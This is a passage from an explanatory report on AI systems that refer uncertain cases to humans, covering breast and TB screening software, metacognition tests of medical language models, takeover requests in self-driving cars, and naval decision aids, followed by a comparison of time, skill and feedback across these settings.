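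The team tested CoDoC on old records. With British mammograms, it referred doubtful exams to the usual two-reader process. The share of healthy women correctly cleared rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, with at least as many cancers found, and the average number of human readings per exam fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Although CoDoC had no information about age, it referred more exams of women over 70, for whom the software raised more false alarms than radiologists did. At an American centre where the software's accuracy had dropped, CoDoC was trained on local cases and then improved on both the software and the local radiologists.

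For tuberculosis, the researchers tried CoDoC with software from five companies, using chest X-rays from Bangladesh. It improved three of the products but not the two most accurate ones. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, they let CoDoC train on the test cases themselves and refer cases in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even then, it hardly improved the two products, because the radiologists weren't better than the software by enough to matter at any level of confidence. In that situation, no rule based on the score can make a handoff worthwhile, and a hospital can find this out from its own records beforehand.

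*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later applied the idea to grading liver scarring. In tests, its system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

### Medical language models

The evidence on medical language models is much thinner and looks contradictory. In 2025, Griot and colleagues concluded that these models lack the metacognition needed for reliable medical reasoning. Their test, MetaMedQA, includes questions whose right answer is missing from the options and questions that nobody could answer. Models that did well on standard medical questions often failed to recognise these. In August 2026, Nazzal reported a more favourable result in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*.

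Nazzal wrote 45 short descriptions of invented patients whose memory problems could come from Alzheimer's disease or depression. Some were clear, some contained conflicting signs, and some left out important information. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, read each description under three differently worded prompts. Each time, it chose a diagnosis, rated its confidence and indicated whether it needed more information. On the cases that had a right answer, its accuracy was 93.5%, its average confidence was 78%, and its AUROC2 was 0.88.

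Griot's and Nazzal's tests differ in what a model has to do. Griot's questions require it to reject every option, or the question itself, and nothing else in the text hints that it should. Kadavath's models also did much worse when "none of the above" replaced an ordinary option. Nazzal's model only had to choose between two reasonable diagnoses, and its prompt included a direct question about whether information was missing. A model could therefore pass Nazzal's test and fail Griot's. The studies also used different models, and newer ones might do better on Griot's questions.

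Nazzal's figures also rest on very few mistakes. The model made seven errors in 108 trials, five of them on the same three patients, who had moderate signs of Alzheimer's mixed with signs of depression. On these patients it was right 44% of the time and 73% confident. Missing information lowered its confidence by about 5 points, but conflicting information had no clear effect. Its M-ratio was only 0.31, though seven errors are too few for a good estimate. GPT-5.5 made no errors on these cases, so its AUROC2 couldn't be calculated.

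The small model failed to give a warning when the signs conflicted, which is when a doctor most needs one. Neither study tested whether patients do better when a doctor takes over the doubtful cases.

### Taking back the wheel

Some cars drive themselves under limited conditions and let the driver look away from the road, provided that the driver takes over when the car asks. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, sets rules for cars that do this on motorways and similar roads. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. The regulation calls the request to take over a transition demand, and the handoff works as follows:

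1. The car detects that it is about to reach the limits of what it can handle. It may know this in advance, as with a motorway exit, or not, as with roadworks or bad weather. If it knows in advance, it must ask early enough to stop before that point should the driver not respond.
2. It alerts the driver and keeps driving. Within 4 seconds, the warning must become more urgent and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration.
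3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the first alert. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, usually braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may begin at once.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. Braking to a stop at the usual deceleration limit takes another 9 seconds and 160 metres. The car must therefore detect a problem well before it becomes dangerous. A warning of immediate danger comes too late for a handoff, so the regulation requires the car to deal with an imminent collision itself.

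Ten seconds is enough for many drivers but not all. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. The median was about 4.5 seconds, or 6 if they had been reading. Drivers can need longer to steer steadily again. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, this took 35 to 40 seconds. A driver could satisfy the regulation by taking over after 8 seconds and still drive poorly for the next half-minute, on a stretch of road the car could not handle.

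To reduce this risk, the car also has to monitor the driver, for example by checking eye and body movements. If the driver seems unavailable and doesn't react to a warning, the car must start a transition demand even if it is driving well. Handover therefore depends on an estimate of the driver's state as well as the car's.

### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Driverless taxis have no driver on board to take over. A remote operator sees the street only through cameras, over a connection that may lag or drop, and can't be relied on to take over steering within a few seconds, so these cars must be able to reach a safe state without help. For less urgent problems, such as an unclear road closure, the car can slow down or wait and send remote staff a question. At Waymo, the largest American operator, staff give the car information, but its software still controls the driving.

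This solves the problem of speed but not workload. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm that this is safe. The company reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo's staffing may have been adequate for an ordinary day, when few cars need help at the same time, but a single event that affects the whole fleet can overload the staff.

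Stopping is also safe only if the car assesses its situation correctly. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over towards the kerb, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. This dragged her about 6 metres and injured her further.

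### Naval decision aids

Defence researchers have proposed similar handoffs for software that helps crews choose targets and tactics. Bonnie Johnson, a systems engineer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, wants such aids to assess themselves. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, a project poster by Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), lists four ways to make them safe: designing out hazards, adding safety margins by checking the training data, making the system fail safely (which includes metacognition), and putting safeguards such as audits and training around its use.

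A later presentation, *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022), describes an aid that would recognise uncertainty in its predictions or signs of a possible failure, alert the operators and return to manual operation. It lists 14 abilities this might require, including detecting unfamiliar situations, predicting poor performance, judging how complex a situation is, and keeping a memory of past errors. Johnson describes how these parts would fit together but reports no test of an aid that has them.

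The closest thing to data in the presentation comes from a student's thesis on defending a ship against drone swarms with a laser. In simulated battles, the ship won 66% of the time when it shot at the nearest drone first and 89% when it shot at armed drones first. Three kinds of classifier then predicted whether the ship would win. They were right in 77% to 86% of test battles under the first tactic and 79% to 97% under the second. Always predicting a win would be right about 66% of the time under the first tactic and 89% under the second, so the least accurate classifier probably did worse than that under the second tactic. The classifiers' accuracy figures are rough because there were only 34 or 35 test battles for each tactic.

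Returning to manual operation is harder to justify in air defence than in a clinic. A missile that appears 25 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, will arrive in about 83 seconds. If the aid takes 40 seconds to report low confidence, the crew has 43 left to understand the situation and act. The aid's confidence is also most likely to be low when many threats arrive together, which is when the crew has least attention to spare. Johnson lists enemies feeding the system false data as a risk. An enemy who learned what triggers a handoff could force one at the worst moment.

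A Canadian project is preparing to test a self-assessing aid on a slower task, judging whether ships are a threat. The aid, called Cognitive Shadow, learns to imitate an expert's decisions. A second model predicts how reliable the first will be in a given situation, as separate error predictors do for language models. *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) reports the first phase, in which 35 people, mostly students, did the task without any aid.

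Each participant completed a training round and three further 12-minute scenarios, each with 30 ships. Every ship had seven features, such as whether its tracking signal was on. Participants had to label a ship friendly if up to two features were suspicious, uncertain if three or four were, and suspect if five or more were. The features changed during each scenario, so participants had to keep checking.

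They classified about 81% of ships correctly. In the three main scenarios, they correctly labelled 96% to 97% of friendly ships but only 60% to 75% of suspect ones, and most of their errors understated the threat a ship posed. The researchers excluded four low-scoring participants as outliers, so the true average is probably a little lower.

Later phases will add the aid's recommendations and then its confidence in each one, so there is no evidence yet that its self-assessment helps. The task may also be too simple to show much, because a short program could count the suspicious features perfectly, whereas a real ship's intentions may stay unclear even after a careful count. The researchers plan to train the aid on participants' decisions from this first phase. If it reproduces those decisions closely, it may also learn to underrate threats. Its estimates of its own reliability would then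 help only if they were based on comparing its recommendations with the true answers rather than with the participants' choices.

### Time, skill and feedback

| | Breast screening | Cars that ask the driver to take over | Naval air defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the person to act | Days | About 10 seconds before the car starts to stop | Often seconds to minutes, set by the attacker |
| Person's skill on referred cases | Measurable from past exams | Reduced by having looked away | No published test of a self-assessing aid |
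| Feedback on errors | Weeks for recalled women, years for missed cancers | Immediate after a crash, but crashes are rare | Mostly from simulations |

Screening leaves enough time for a handoff. In the London deployment, the software finished a typical exam 18 minutes after the scan and the first human reader got to it two days later, so a referral delays nobody. On the road, there is time for a handoff only if the car detects the problem early enough. For sudden problems, it needs a safe action it can take itself, such as stopping at the roadside. A ship under attack may have no equivalent, since doing nothing can be the most dangerous choice. Maritime surveillance is more like screening, because an operator can often watch a doubtful ship for longer.

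Skill on the referred cases depends partly on practice. Radiologists who read only doubtful exams would still read mammograms every day, though with a different mix of cases. A driver whose car handles all the easy motorway driving gets less practice but still has to take over in roadworks or heavy rain. Simulator training could help, and navies already rely on simulated exercises. However, a crew that trains with an aid also needs to practise working after the aid is lost.

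Feedback is slowest on the cases the machine doesn't hand off. Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers that screening had missed in their older data, and Eisemann and colleagues expect to wait two to three years. A clinic that lets software clear exams could therefore use a bad threshold for a long time before anyone discovered the missed cancers. Random checks of the cleared exams would reveal some errors within weeks. Car makers can replay recorded drives to see what the software would have done, but a recording can't show how a driver would have coped with a handoff that never happened. At sea, a crew may never learn whether a ship they let pass was hostile.
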